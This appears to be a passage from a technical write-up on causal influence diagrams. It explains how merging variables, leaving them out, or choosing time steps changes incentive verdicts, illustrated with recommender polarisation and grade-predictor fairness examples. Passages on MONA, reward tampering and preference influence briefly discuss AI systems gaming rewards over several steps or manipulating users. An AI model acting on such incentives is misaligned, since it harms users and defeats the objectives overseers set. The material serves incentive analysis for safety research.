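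Two merges can also create a cycle together. *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a diagram of the drug lisinopril and the risk of stroke. The drug affects sleep quality, blood pressure affects other illnesses, and medication history affects whether a patient gets the drug. Grouping sleep quality with blood pressure, and age with other illnesses, creates no cycle. Adding medication history to the second group does, because the drug then affects the first group, the first group affects the second, and the second affects the drug.

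The condition on observations is specific to decision problems. In the fitness tracker example, merging the step count with the user's physical activity would let the program see the activity itself, because an arrow into a decision reveals the node's whole value. Deleting the arrow would hide the step count from the program. Either change would produce a different decision problem, with a different set of policies.

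These conditions allow few merges. In the five-node recommender diagram, no two of the three chance nodes (original opinions, model of opinions, influenced opinions) can merge. The grade predictor has five chance nodes, but only two pairs can merge. Education and grade can merge without loss, because all four incentive verdicts are the same for both. Gender and high school can also merge, since the predictor observes both, but their verdicts differ.

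### Incentives that a merge keeps or invents

A legal merge of chance nodes never removes an instrumental control incentive that the graph admits. Suppose a directed path runs from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$. The merge deletes the arrows between members of $T$ and keeps every other arrow, perhaps with one end moved to $t$. Since neither $D$ nor $U$ is in $T$, the path still runs from $D$ to $U$, and it still passes through $X$ or, if $X$ was in $T$, through $t$. It visits no node twice because the merged graph has no cycles. The path therefore meets the criterion, so the merged graph admits the incentive.

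Merging variables can introduce an instrumental control incentive that the original graph does not admit. In a made-up example, posts affect a user's mood $S_1$, and the user's income $S_2$ affects what advertisers pay. Revenue $U$ depends on the posts and on income but not on mood. Neither mood nor income lies on a path from posts to revenue, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive. Merging them into "user state" $S$ creates a path from posts through $S$ to revenue, so the merged graph admits an incentive on $S$.

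This incentive comes from the graph alone. In the merged model, giving the user the state that other posts would have produced changes the mood entry but not the income entry, so revenue stays the same. But the criterion covers every model with the merged graph, including models where posts change people's incomes, even though the modeler knew that posts don't.

A merge can also affect nodes outside the merged group. Suppose income affects revenue through the price of an advertising slot, a node outside the group. In the merged graph, this price lies on a path from the posts to revenue, so it admits an incentive too.

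Nykänen and colleagues give a condition that prevents this. They call a group coherent if, for every outside node with an arrow into the group and every outside node with an arrow from it, some directed path runs from the one to the other through members of the group. Merging a coherent group creates no cycle, and two outside nodes have a directed path between them after the merge only if they had one before. Their subject is estimating causal effects, but the result carries over to incentives:

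- An outside node lies on a path from $D$ to $U$ after the merge only if it did before, so its verdict does not change.
- If the merged node lies on such a path, the path enters from some outside node $p$ and leaves to some outside node $c$. Coherence supplies a path from $p$ to $c$ through actual members, and each of those members admits the incentive in the original graph.

Mood and income do not form a coherent group, because no path leads from posts through the group to revenue. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a merge may create a new path that does not affect utility.

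Even a coherent merge hides which of the merged variables the agent has an incentive to control. *MONA* (2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method meant to prevent an agent from gaming its reward over several steps. Using the same criterion, it proves that an agent trained this way has a control incentive on the state that its action produces but not on any later state, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. Suppose we merge these states into one node called "the future", along with the later actions if those depend on earlier states, since leaving them out would create a cycle. Both agents then have a path from the action through the future to reward, so the diagram no longer shows the difference that the method was designed to make.

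The proof implies that if the answer for a validly merged node is "no", it is also "no" for each variable in it. An analyst can therefore start with a coarse diagram and split only the nodes that get a "yes". Halpern showed that verdicts on actual causation are less stable.

### Race and gender as one node

In the grade predictor example, an illegal merge can change the conclusion about fairness. In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, the university's predictor observes an applicant's gender and high school but not their race, so merging race and gender into "demographics" violates the condition on observations. The merged node has an arrow into high school, inherited from race, and one into the predicted grade, inherited from gender. The table shows whether each graph admits a response incentive when the predictor observes the high school and when it doesn't.

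| Node | High school shown | High school withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Race | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no |
| Demographics (merged) | yes | yes |

When the diagram includes the high school, merging race and gender into "Demographics" hides the "no" for gender. The merged variable gets a "yes", and someone checking for sex discrimination can't tell that the "yes" is due to race.

The merged graph gives the wrong verdict when the high school is withheld from the predictor, which is the remedy Everitt and colleagues proposed. In that graph, demographics still leads through high school, education and grade to accuracy, and no other observation blocks that path any longer. Demographics is now a requisite observation, so its arrow into the prediction stays in the minimal reduction. A reader would wrongly conclude that the remedy had failed, because the modeler drew the predictor as if it could see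 race.

Making the merge legal corrects the second error but not the first. Suppose the university also hides gender, so the predictor observes only the high school. Race and gender can now legally merge into demographics, which admits a response incentive through the high school, even though gender no longer has any path to the prediction.

### Reading causes from a merged graph

Researchers outside AI safety have studied merged graphs because they often don't know the arrows between variables within a group. A doctor may be sure that a patient's medical history affects both the choice of drug and the outcome, without knowing how the items in that history affect each other. Anand and colleagues call the merged graph a cluster DAG (directed acyclic graph) and use it to represent every detailed graph that merges into it. Conclusions are safe if they hold for all of these graphs. The researchers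 prove results for three kinds of question.

If some clusters d-separate two others in the merged graph, they also do so in every detailed graph that merges into it, so the two are independent given the separating clusters. If they don't, the separation fails in at least one of those detailed graphs, but not necessarily in the true one, because a path that appears open in the merged graph may be blocked inside a cluster. The path from posts to revenue was blocked this way in the example with mood and income.

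This theorem extends the earlier proof to the other incentives. If an observation is nonrequisite after a legal merge, it was also nonrequisite in the original graph, because the same d-separation holds there. The merged graph's minimal reduction therefore keeps every arrow that the original's minimal reduction keeps, and the paths that indicate a response incentive or value of control survive. Value of information survives wherever its definition still applies. That definition no longer applies to the merged "user state" because the state is downstream of the posts, even though it contains income, which has value of information in the original graph.

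The next kind of question is about the effects of interventions. Anand and colleagues show that the do-calculus, a set of rules for computing such effects from observed data, is valid on a cluster DAG, as is the standard algorithm based on it. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the data determine it without an experiment. In the full lisinopril diagram, the drug's effect on stroke is identifiable by comparing patients with the same blood pressure and medication history. If we merge age, blood pressure, other illnesses and medication history into one node and leave sleep quality on its own, it is still identifiable, by a different formula:

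$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(s \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', s) P(x')$$

This formula combines the effect of the drug $x$ on sleep $s$ with the effect of sleep on stroke $y$. But if we merge sleep quality with blood pressure, and age with other illnesses, the drug's effect on stroke is no longer identifiable. Holding the merged sleep and blood pressure node fixed would also hold sleep fixed, and the drug changes sleep. In another example from the same paper, merging two treatments, two outcomes and two covariates into three nodes makes an effect unidentifiable. Keeping either the treatments or the covariates separate makes it identifiable again.

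If an effect is identifiable in the merged graph, it is identifiable in the original, but an effect identifiable in the original may not be identifiable in the merged graph. Work on when the reverse holds began with *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021), which defines transit clusters, groups that information flows through, and gives an algorithm for finding all of them in a graph. Nykänen and colleagues relax its conditions. They prove, for example, that if no unrecorded cause affects both a member of a coherent group and a variable outside it, merging the group doesn't change whether any effect between outside variables is identifiable. Using related conditions, they make three such merges in a row in a diagram of what leads people to take sleep medication. They note that their conditions are sufficient but not complete.

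*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the merged graph have no cycles. Its rules for interventions apply to any grouping of variables, and when a rule fails, it also fails in some detailed graph compatible with the merged one. One could use these rules to study a recommender modeled with a single opinion node, but the incentive criteria apply only to acyclic diagrams.

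All of these results are about effects between whole clusters. *Identifying macro causal effects in a C DMG over ADMGs* calls these macro effects and distinguishes them from micro effects, which hold between individual variables. If a diagram combines gender with other variables into a single demographics variable, the effect of gender alone is a micro effect, so these results don't cover it.

The last kind of question is counterfactual, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive needs it. Anand and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model there is a model over the clusters, with the cluster DAG as its graph, that gives the same probabilities for all counterfactuals about whole clusters. The utility that would result if a cluster $X$ took the value it has under decision $d$ is such a case, because

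$$P(U_{X_d} = u) = \sum_x P(U_x = u, X_d = x)$$

and the theorem covers the probabilities on the right. A legal merge also leaves the available policies unchanged. The merged model is therefore exactly right about whether the group as a whole carries an incentive, though this can differ from the answer for each member.

### When a group and its members disagree

The proof that merging keeps incentives was about what graphs admit. In a particular model, merging can remove an incentive that both members have. Suppose a post is either inflammatory ($D=1$) or calm ($D=0$), and an inflammatory post adds one unit of advertising revenue $X$ and one unit of moderation cost $Z$:

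$$X = D, \quad Z = D, \quad U = X - Z$$

Utility is 0 whatever the system does, so every policy is optimal. Suppose a policy picks inflammatory posts with probability $p$. If revenue alone took the value it has under inflammatory posts, expected utility would be $1-p$, and if it took the value it has under calm posts, expected utility would be $-p$. These can't both be 0, so under every policy at least one of these changes to revenue alone would change expected utility, and $X$ carries an instrumental control incentive. The same reasoning applies to $Z$. If $X$ and $Z$ both took their values under the same kind of post, utility would still be 0, so the pair carries no incentive.

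The example also works without a tie between policies. If posting inflammatory content ($D=1$) earns an extra reward of 0.1, it becomes the only optimal policy, with a utility of 0.1. Replacing its revenue with the revenue from calm posts lowers the utility to $-0.9$, but replacing both revenue and cost leaves it at 0.1.

The result for the pair better predicts what this system will do, because the system cannot change revenue without changing cost. The results for the single nodes show what would matter if it could change them separately. Without the extra reward, a system that could set both nodes freely would choose $X=1$ and $Z=0$ and get 1, so the pair has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

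The opposite case, in which two variables carry an instrumental control incentive together but not separately, is more worrying for a safety analysis. Let $X$ be whether a recommender's user has formed a habit of opening the app and $Z$ whether they are angry enough to come back and argue. Inflammatory posts ($D=1$) cause both, and either is enough to bring the user back, so $X=D$, $Z=D$ and $U=\max(X,Z)$. The system chooses inflammatory posts and gets utility 1. If we remove only the habit or only the anger, the other still brings the user back, so neither variable alone carries an instrumental control incentive. Removing both lowers utility to 0, so the pair does carry one. Testing the variables one at a time would miss this incentive.

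A definition can avoid this by considering sets of variables rather than testing each variable on its own. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) does so for a related concept, intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Under its definition, variables count as intended if they belong to a smallest set that meets its conditions.

Response incentives have the same problem with backups. If a predictor observes two inputs that always agree, one optimal policy uses only the first and another uses only the second. Neither input has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can ignore either one and use the other. But if the inputs matter for accuracy, every optimal policy responds to the pair.

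Two variables can also have value of information together when neither has any alone. Let $A$ and $B$ be two fair coins, and let the system win 1 if its guess $D$ equals $A$ xor $B$, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. A blind guess wins half the time. Seeing only one coin doesn't improve on this, because the other is still equally likely to match it or differ. If the system sees both, it always wins.

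| What the system sees | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | – |
| $A$ only | 0.5 | 0 |
| $B$ only | 0.5 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 0.5 |

The graph allows each coin to have value of information, since both point directly to utility. In this model, though, neither coin has any on its own, so a reviewer who approved data fields one by one because each was useless to the system could end up approving both coins. Two variables can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. If $B$ is a copy of $A$ and the system has to guess $A$, observing either coin is worth 0.5, and observing both is still worth only 0.5.

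A pair of variables is never worth less to the system than one of them alone, because the system can ignore the other. This saves the reviewer from testing the more than one million combinations of twenty fields, because if all twenty together have no value, no smaller set does either. The same shortcut does not work for instrumental control incentives. In the revenue example, both variables have an incentive but the pair has none, while in the habit example the pair has one but neither variable does.

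## Leaving variables out and drawing arrows that are not causal

A merged node still holds every value of the variables it replaces, but most of the world has no node in the diagram. The recommender diagram, for example, has no variable for how well the user slept or what else they have been reading. Marginalising a variable means removing it while keeping the model of the remaining variables correct. An analyst can marginalise any chance node that the decision-maker does not observe, but the result is not always a causal influence diagram.

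### Removing a node step by step

*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) breaks the removal of a variable $W$ into steps. The modeler draws an arrow from every cause of $W$ to every effect of $W$, then deletes the arrows into $W$. The function for each effect now computes $W$ internally from $W$'s causes and $W$'s noise, so the node represents only the noise. If only one remaining variable depends on this noise, it becomes part of that variable's own noise term and the modeler can delete the node. If two or more variables depend on it, their noise terms share a component and are no longer independent.

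In the five-node recommender diagram, influenced opinions have two causes (posts and original opinions) and one effect (clicks). Removing influenced opinions adds an arrow from original opinions to clicks and requires no other change. Original opinions have no causes and two effects, the model of the user and the influenced opinions. Removing original opinions adds no arrow, but the two effects remain correlated even if every user sees the same posts, because both depend on the user's original opinions.

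The usual sign for this leftover dependence is a double-headed arrow. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), a double-headed arrow between two variables means that some noise term enters both of their functions. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) gives rules for removing a whole group of nodes at once. If the original graph has only ordinary arrows, they come to this:

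- $A$ gets an ordinary arrow to $B$ if a directed path leads from $A$ to $B$ and every node in between belongs to the group.
- $A$ and $B$ get a double-headed arrow if some node in the group has a directed path to each of them, again with only removed nodes in between.

Evans proves that the order in which variables are removed makes no difference. He also shows that arrows joining two variables at a time lose information when three or more share a cause. Suppose three sensors all copy one hidden coin, and a modeler tries to replace the coin with three independent hidden causes, one for each pair of sensors. Let $A$ be the cause shared by sensors 1 and 2, and $B$ the cause shared by sensors 1 and 3. Once $A$ is fixed, the remaining influences on sensors 1 and 2 are independent, so the two can always agree only if neither still varies. Sensor 1 therefore depends on $A$ alone. By the same argument,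 it depends on $B$ alone. Since $A$ and $B$ are independent, sensor 1 cannot vary, even though the coin it copies does. Evans therefore uses a single mark that joins all three variables. This matters for a model with numbers, but arrows between pairs are enough for d-separation.

### Which verdicts survive

An instrumental control incentive on $X$ requires a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If such a path ran through a removed node, a new arrow joins the nodes on either side of that node. Removal never creates such a path, because every new arrow stands for a directed path in the original graph. So if the analyst removes only chance nodes, a remaining node admits an instrumental control incentive exactly when it did before. Merging nodes can introduce these incentives where the original graph had none.

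This holds even if the modeler forgets the double-headed arrows, because the criterion ignores them. But a particular model with that mistake can miss an incentive that the graph admits. In a made-up example, a recommender decides whether to show a post that agrees with the user's politics ($D=0$) or clashes with them ($D=1$). The user's politics $L$ are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another component finds a post with the right slant, $X = D \text{ xor } L$. The user clicks only if the slant differs from their politics, so $U = X \text{ xor } L$. Showing a clashing post gives utility 1. If that post had the slant an agreeing post would have had, utility would be 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the slant. If the modeler leaves out $L$ and treats the noise in $X$ and $U$ as independent, each slant is equally likely whatever the system decides, and the user clicks with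 probability 1/2 whatever the slant. The model then has no instrumental control incentive on the slant.

Value of information depends on which variables are independent, and this is easy to get wrong when variables are left out. According to *An Asymmetric Independence Model for Causal Discovery on Path Spaces* (2025), a marginalised graph uses double-headed arrows to represent the independences among the remaining variables. If the modeler omits these arrows, the graph implies independences that do not exist. The same error can affect response incentives, because their criterion first deletes the nonrequisite observations. It can also affect value of control when a variable influences utility only through what the system observes.

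### A dropped common cause

In the coin game, the system makes a guess $D$ and earns a utility $U$ of 1 if the guess matches a fair coin $L$. Let $X=L$ be a copy of the coin. Seeing $X$ reveals the coin, so $X$ has a value of information of 0.5. The graph has arrows from $L$ to $X$, from $L$ to $U$ and from $D$ to $U$. The criterion also allows $X$ to have value of information, because information can flow from $X$ through $L$ to $U$.

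If the modeler drops $L$ and draws nothing in its place, $X$ has no arrows left. An isolated node is d-separated from every other node, so the criterion gives $X$ no value of information. That conclusion is correct for every model with this graph and independent noise, but the actual situation is not one of those models.

A SCIM cannot include a double-headed arrow, because Everitt and colleagues define SCIMs to have mutually independent noise terms. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) require the same of their multi-agent diagrams in *Discovering Agents*. The theorems about incentives therefore do not cover graphs that contain double-headed arrows.

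The recommender diagram fails in the same way. Without the original opinions, the user model affects only the posts and is independent of the clicks given the posts. Under the criteria, the user model is then nonrequisite and has no value of information, response incentive or value of control, although it has all three in the full diagram. An analyst who left out the original opinions as background would conclude that knowing its users does not help a recommender.

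A simple remedy is to keep $L$ as a chance node without an arrow into the decision. Everitt and colleagues note that chance nodes often represent variables the decision-maker does not see, so the diagram can include a hidden cause. The modeler need not know what the cause is. Evans shows that replacing each mark of leftover dependence with a single node that has no causes leaves the model of the remaining variables unchanged. Some hidden causes can share a node. If age affects what people read and click on, and income affects only what they click on, one "background" node can stand for both, because age affects everything that income affects.

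### A dropped observation

Variables that the decision-maker observes need separate treatment. Suppose the analyst leaves the high school out of the grade predictor's diagram, although the real predictor sees it. A made-up example illustrates how this affects the analysis of race. Applicants belong to two racial groups of equal size. Three in five attend the school typical of their group, which is strong for one group and weak for the other. Regardless of group, one in five attends a strong school and one in five a weak school. Applicants from strong schools get high grades, the rest get low ones, and the predictor earns 1 for a correct prediction.

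The real predictor sees the school and is always right, so knowing an applicant's race would add nothing. But for 60% of applicants, the school and hence the prediction would have been different if their race had been different. In the diagram without the school, the predictor sees only gender and is right half the time. Knowing race would raise that to 80%, so race appears to have a value of information of 0.3. Race also appears to have no response incentive, since nothing connects it to the prediction.

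| Diagram | Response incentive on race | Value of information of race |
|---|---|---|
| School drawn as an observation | yes | no |
| School left out | no | yes |
| School removed, its causes joined to its effects | yes | yes |

Leaving out the school makes both verdicts wrong. The false "no" is more harmful because it hides unfairness that the objective rewards.

The recipe for marginalising doesn't help in the last row. It adds an arrow from race to the prediction, which in a causal influence diagram means that the predictor sees race. The recipe works by folding the removed variable into the functions of its effects, but a decision has no function until someone chooses a policy. Once a policy is in place, one can fold the school into it, but the prediction is then an ordinary chance node and no decision is left to analyse. Kenton and colleagues work through one example with a repeated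 bandit, but leave a general account of marginalising in diagrams with decisions to future work.

Nonrequisite observations are an exception. The modeler can delete gender, for example, together with its arrow into the prediction. By the rules of d-separation, removing a nonrequisite observation doesn't change whether any other observation is requisite, and it doesn't give value of information to any unobserved variable that had none.

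### Arrows with the right statistics and the wrong causes

Adding an arrow from $X$ to $U$ only partly repairs the coin diagram without $L$. In the new model, $X$ is a fair coin and utility is 1 if $D=X$. This model has the same joint distribution of $X$, $D$ and $U$ as the original under every policy, and it correctly gives $X$ a value of information of 0.5. But the arrow also means that setting $X$ changes utility, so the model gives $X$ a value of control of 0.5, which only the coin itself should have. In the original model, setting $X$ does not affect the hidden coin, so the value of control of $X$ is zero.

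Decision analysts could accept non-causal arrows, because influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning, and finding the best choice requires only the right distribution of outcomes under each policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that their results on value of information don't need causal arrows either. The other three incentives do need them, and they show this in an appendix with two pairs of diagrams. In each pair, the joint distributions are identical under every policy, but only one diagram follows the causal structure.

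In one pair, the rival diagram lacks an arrow from $X$ to $U$. For a made-up version, let $D$ be a calm (0) or inflammatory (1) post and $X$ the user's anger on a scale from 0 to 2. Posts set the anger, $X=D$, and clicks equal the anger, $U=X$. In the rival diagram the anger is a side effect and clicks follow the posts directly, $U=D$. Under any policy, all three variables are 1 after an inflammatory post and 0 after a calm one, in both models. But in the causal model, replacing the anger with what a calm post would have produced lowers clicks from 1 to 0, and a system that could set the anger would choose 2. In the rival model neither change affects clicks. (If anger had only the values 0 and 1, the system would already reach the best value, and the causal model would have the control incentive without value of control.)

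In the other pair, the rival diagram reverses an arrow. Let $Y$ be whether today is a public holiday, which has probability 1/2, and let $X$ be whether the user has free time, with $X=Y$. The system sees $X$ and chooses a long or a short video. A long video gives a utility of 2 if the user is free, a short one gives 1 if the user is busy, and any mismatch gives 0. The best policy matches the video to the user's time and gets 1.5 on average. If every day were a holiday, it would get 2, so $Y$ has a value of control of 0.5. Every optimal policy also responds to $Y$, because changing whether it is a holiday changes the user's time and so the video. In the rival diagram, free time causes the holiday. The joint distribution is the same, but changing $Y$ now affects neither the video nor the utility.

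| Variable | Incentive | Causal diagram | Rival diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | value of control | 1 | 0 |
| Anger | instrumental control incentive | yes | no |
| Holiday | value of control | 0.5 | 0 |
| Holiday | response incentive | yes | no |

All four diagrams meet an older and weaker standard of causality from Heckerman and Shachter, which requires every variable that responds to the decision to be its descendant. That standard allows counterfactual reasoning only downstream of the decision, but a response incentive concerns changes upstream.

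Since the distributions agree under every policy, a company could not find out by varying its posts which of the two anger diagrams is right. It would have to change users' anger in some other way while keeping the posts the same, and see whether clicks change. It could learn even less from passive data. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models* constructs two models with the same observed distribution, one in which two variables affect each other and one in which the first does not depend on the second, and shows that they differ under interventions.

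An analyst who is unsure whether anger affects clicks can draw arrows to clicks from both posts and anger. The resulting graph covers both models and admits the incentive. This doesn't work when the direction of an arrow is unknown, because two opposite arrows form a cycle. The analyst then has to check two diagrams, one for each direction, and can rule out an incentive only if it is absent from both.

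### A test for dropping a variable

These results give a test that an analyst can apply to each candidate for removal:

1. Keep decision and utility nodes, since Kenton and colleagues show that the roles of the other nodes can change without them. Keep any variable whose own incentives are in question.
2. If the decision-maker observes the variable, keep it unless it is nonrequisite. If it is nonrequisite, delete its arrow into the decision and go on to the next step.
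3. Count the remaining variables that it affects, either directly or through other variables that are also leaving the diagram. If there are none or only one, join its causes to its effects and drop it.
4. If there are two or more, keep it or put an unlabelled chance node in its place. The only exception is a variable that its causes determine completely, because it has no noise of its own for its effects to share.

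The table applies the test to the examples so far, taking each variable on its own.

| Variable | Observed | Remaining effects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | no | model of opinions, influenced opinions | keep |
| Influenced opinions | no | clicks | can go, unless the question is about manipulation |
| Model of opinions | yes, requisite | posts | keep |
| Gender | yes, nonrequisite | none after step 2 | can go |
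| High school | yes, requisite | prediction, education | keep |
| Education | no | grade | can go |
| Hidden coin $L$ | no | $X$, utility | keep |

The test works only for variables that the analyst has thought of. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) uses double-headed arrows to mark where there *may* be common causes outside the diagram, and an analyst can use unlabelled chance nodes for the same purpose. Adding one between every pair of variables would make every observation requisite and the analysis useless, so the analyst has to judge each case. In the fitness tracker example, suppose the distance estimate used the wearer's height as well as the step count, and taller people needed more calories. Height would then be a common cause of the estimate and the utility. The estimate would give the program information that the step count does not, and an analyst who left height out of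 the diagram would reach the wrong verdict.

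## Choosing time steps and horizon

A recommender may show a user thousands of posts, but a causal influence diagram has a fixed number of nodes and no cycles. The modeler must decide how many rounds to draw, how long each one lasts, and whether each gets its own decision node. The five-node recommender diagram represents a whole series of posts as one decision, which affects the incentives it can show.

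### Three ways to draw repetition

A one-step diagram shows what the system sees, one choice, and the reward that follows. Everitt and colleagues consider one decision enough for supervised learning and for contextual bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly sees some information, picks an option, and collects a reward. One step is enough in these cases because the choice in one round doesn't change the situation in the next. If it does, a one-step diagram has no node to represent the later effect.

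An unrolled diagram repeats the variables for each time step and gives each step its own decision. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws Markov decision processes this way. In its diagrams, the agent's action and the current state determine the next state, and every state yields a reward. An unrolled diagram shows what the agent can observe at each decision and what that decision can affect, but it has several decision nodes, and most incentive criteria apply only to diagrams with one.

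The third option is a single node for the choice of the whole policy, made before the first round. The individual actions become chance nodes that follow the policy, so the single-decision criteria apply again. The drawback is that the policy node comes before everything the system will observe. If we redraw the grade predictor so that the decision is the choice of a prediction rule during training, the prediction becomes a chance node with arrows from the rule and the high school. No path leads from race to the rule, so the graph admits no response incentive on race, even though the chosen rule treats applicants differently if their race led them to a different school. The graph with one decision per applicant did admit this incentive. Both results are correct for their own decision nodes, but assessing fairness requires the diagram with one decision per applicant.

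### A recommender over two steps

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post now and one later. The table gives made-up probabilities that the user clicks. The user starts out moderate. After seeing a polarising post and either clicking or not, the user becomes polarised. A neutral post does not change the user's views.

| User's opinion | Neutral post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
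| Polarised | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In a one-step diagram the neutral post is the better choice, with 0.5 clicks against 0.4. The opinion after the post has an arrow from the post but none to the click, because the user has already clicked or not. The diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on it. (The earlier recommender diagram did admit one, because its single decision covered a series of posts.)

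In a two-step diagram the opinion leads to the second click, so a path runs from the first post through opinion to utility, and the graph admits the incentive. Let the system weight the second click by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Its best second post is neutral for a moderate user and polarising for a polarised one, so the two plans worth comparing have these values:

$$\text{neutral: } 0.5 + 0.5\gamma \qquad \text{polarising: } 0.4 + 0.8\gamma$$

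Polarising the user costs 0.1 now and gains $0.3\gamma$ later, so it becomes the better plan once $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3.

The incentive is present at smaller values of $\gamma$, before the system's behaviour changes. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the system still shows the neutral post and gets 0.6. If the user then had the opinion that a polarising post would have produced, the system would get $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.66$. The two values differ for every positive $\gamma$, so the incentive exists even when the optimal system shows the neutral post. It disappears only at $\gamma = 0$, which amounts to deleting the second utility node. We can therefore use a graph to distinguish a system that ignores the future from one that doesn't, but not to determine how much weight on the future would change the system's behaviour.

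The threshold for $\gamma$ also depends on how many rounds the modeler includes. If the user stays polarised and sees $n$ more posts, polarising is the better choice when $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^n > 1/3$. The threshold falls to about 0.26 for $n=2$ and to 0.25 for an infinite horizon.

The next table gives the verdicts on the user's opinion after the first post. In the two-step diagram, the system chooses the second post after observing that opinion, and each row holds the rule for the other post fixed.

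| Decision | Value of information | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post in a one-step diagram | – | no | no |
| First of two posts | – | no | yes |
| Second of two posts | yes | yes | no |
| Whole policy | – | no | yes |

The policy node shows the control incentive but not that it comes from the first post. It also hides any benefit the system gets from seeing the opinion before it picks the second post. With the numbers above, this benefit is zero because the system can work out the opinion from its first choice. If polarising posts worked on only half of users, the benefit would be 0.05 at $\gamma=1$, since the best plan would yield 1.05 with that observation and 1 without it.

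Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to influence users, but the system may still influence them. If polarising posts got 0.6 clicks from moderate users, a one-step system would show those posts and polarise everyone as a by-product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies agents that can change the preferences they serve, notes that instrumental control incentives exclude such accidental influence, so it adopts a broader and more conservative definition of influence incentives.

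### Several decisions in one diagram

The single-decision test for useless observations can give the wrong answer when a diagram has more than one decision. Suppose the weather has no effect on clicks, but the system sees it before choosing each of two posts, and also sees the first post when it chooses the second. The test classifies the weather as requisite for the first post, because there is an open path from the weather through the second post to the clicks. But the weather doesn't help in choosing the second post, since the system already knows the first post. Deleting the arrow from the weather to the second post closes the path, so we can delete the arrow to the first post too.

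This repeated deletion comes from earlier work by Nilsson and Lauritzen, who showed that the order of deletions doesn't matter. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) prove that the procedure is complete for observed chance nodes, meaning that if an arrow from a chance node into a decision survives, some model with that graph gives the observation positive value.

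The proof for one decision doesn't carry over to two successive decisions. It builds a model in which the system has to copy what it sees in order to win. Suppose both decisions see a coin, and the system earns 1 if the second one names the side it shows. Seeing the coin at the first decision then adds nothing, because the system can see it at the second. To make the first observation matter, van Merwijk and colleagues add two secret bits, one for each side of the coin. The first decision determines which bit the system sees at the second. At the second decision, the system picks one of the bits and claims a value for it. It earns 1 if the claim is true and another 1 if it picked the bit for the side the coin shows. A system that sees the coin at both decisions can always earn 2, by revealing the bit for that side. If it sees the coin only at the second decision, it can earn at most 1.75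 on average, so seeing the coin at the first decision adds 0.25.

Their result covers soluble diagrams, in which the system can choose its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To test this, the modeler adds a parent $\Pi^i$ to each decision $D^i$, standing for its rule. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for every $i$,

$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid Pa(D^i) \cup \{D^i\}$$

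where $\Pi^{<i}$ are the rules of earlier decisions and $U(D^i)$ the utilities that $D^i$ can affect. A system that remembers all its past observations and decisions always passes.

A diagram may be insoluble if the recommender forgets what it observed earlier. Suppose it sees the user's original opinion when it picks the first post, but at the second step it can look up only which post it showed. The first post is then evidence about the user, but what the recommender can infer from it depends on the rule that picked it. This makes the diagram insoluble, so the completeness theorem doesn't apply.

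In a causal influence diagram, a system can use its past actions as memory. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which a system observes a coin when making its first decision. When making its second, it observes only the first decision and must say how the coin landed. If its first decision copies the coin, it always wins. If it couldn't observe the first decision, it would win half the time, so the observation has a value of 0.5. Neither of the general criteria the paper reviews can settle whether this graph allows the observation to have positive value.

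They prove that information can have value in a wide class of insoluble diagrams, but they leave open whether the strongest known criterion, by Lee and Bareinboim, is complete. Their proof depends on granularity. In one of their graphs, an intermediate decision with two possible values could pass on a one-bit secret, which would make the observation under study redundant, so they have to make the secret larger than the decision can carry. Whether a system could smuggle information from one step to the next therefore depends partly on how many values each action can take.

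Past decisions need separate treatment, even in soluble diagrams. If a first choice affects both the second choice and the utility, the deletion procedure keeps the arrow between the two choices. But a system with no other observations can fix its first choice in advance, so it gains nothing by observing that choice when it makes the second.

These results concern value of information. van Merwijk and colleagues leave the other three incentives in multi-decision diagrams to future work. A year later, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) still described existing work on incentives as limited to one agent and one decision. The complete criteria in Carey's 2024 thesis are also for single-decision settings.

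The same 2022 paper does contain a rule for merging decisions, though only to help with the proof. Two decision nodes can become one if the second observes the first decision, everything the first observed, and nothing else. Every policy for the separate decisions then corresponds to a policy for the merged one. A recommender's ten picks can be merged if it chooses them all at once and displays them as a page, but not if it waits for the reaction to each post before picking the next, because the merged node would have to observe reactions to posts it hasn't yet chosen.

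### Fixing the later decisions

To use the single-decision criteria on an unrolled diagram, an analyst can assign rules to all later decisions, which turns them into ordinary chance nodes and leaves one decision. Everitt and colleagues mention this method and credit it to Shachter. The *MONA* paper, which describes a training method that optimizes only one step ahead, similarly applies the single-decision criterion to a separate diagram for each action.

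The result depends on the rules the analyst assigns. In the two-step recommender, three rules for the second post lead to different first choices:

| Rule for the second post | Neutral first | Polarising first | Polarising is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | $0.5+0.5\gamma$ | $0.4+0.3\gamma$ | never |
| Always polarising | $0.5+0.4\gamma$ | $0.4+0.8\gamma$ | $\gamma > 1/4$ |
| Suited to the user's opinion | $0.5+0.5\gamma$ | $0.4+0.8\gamma$ | $\gamma > 1/3$ |

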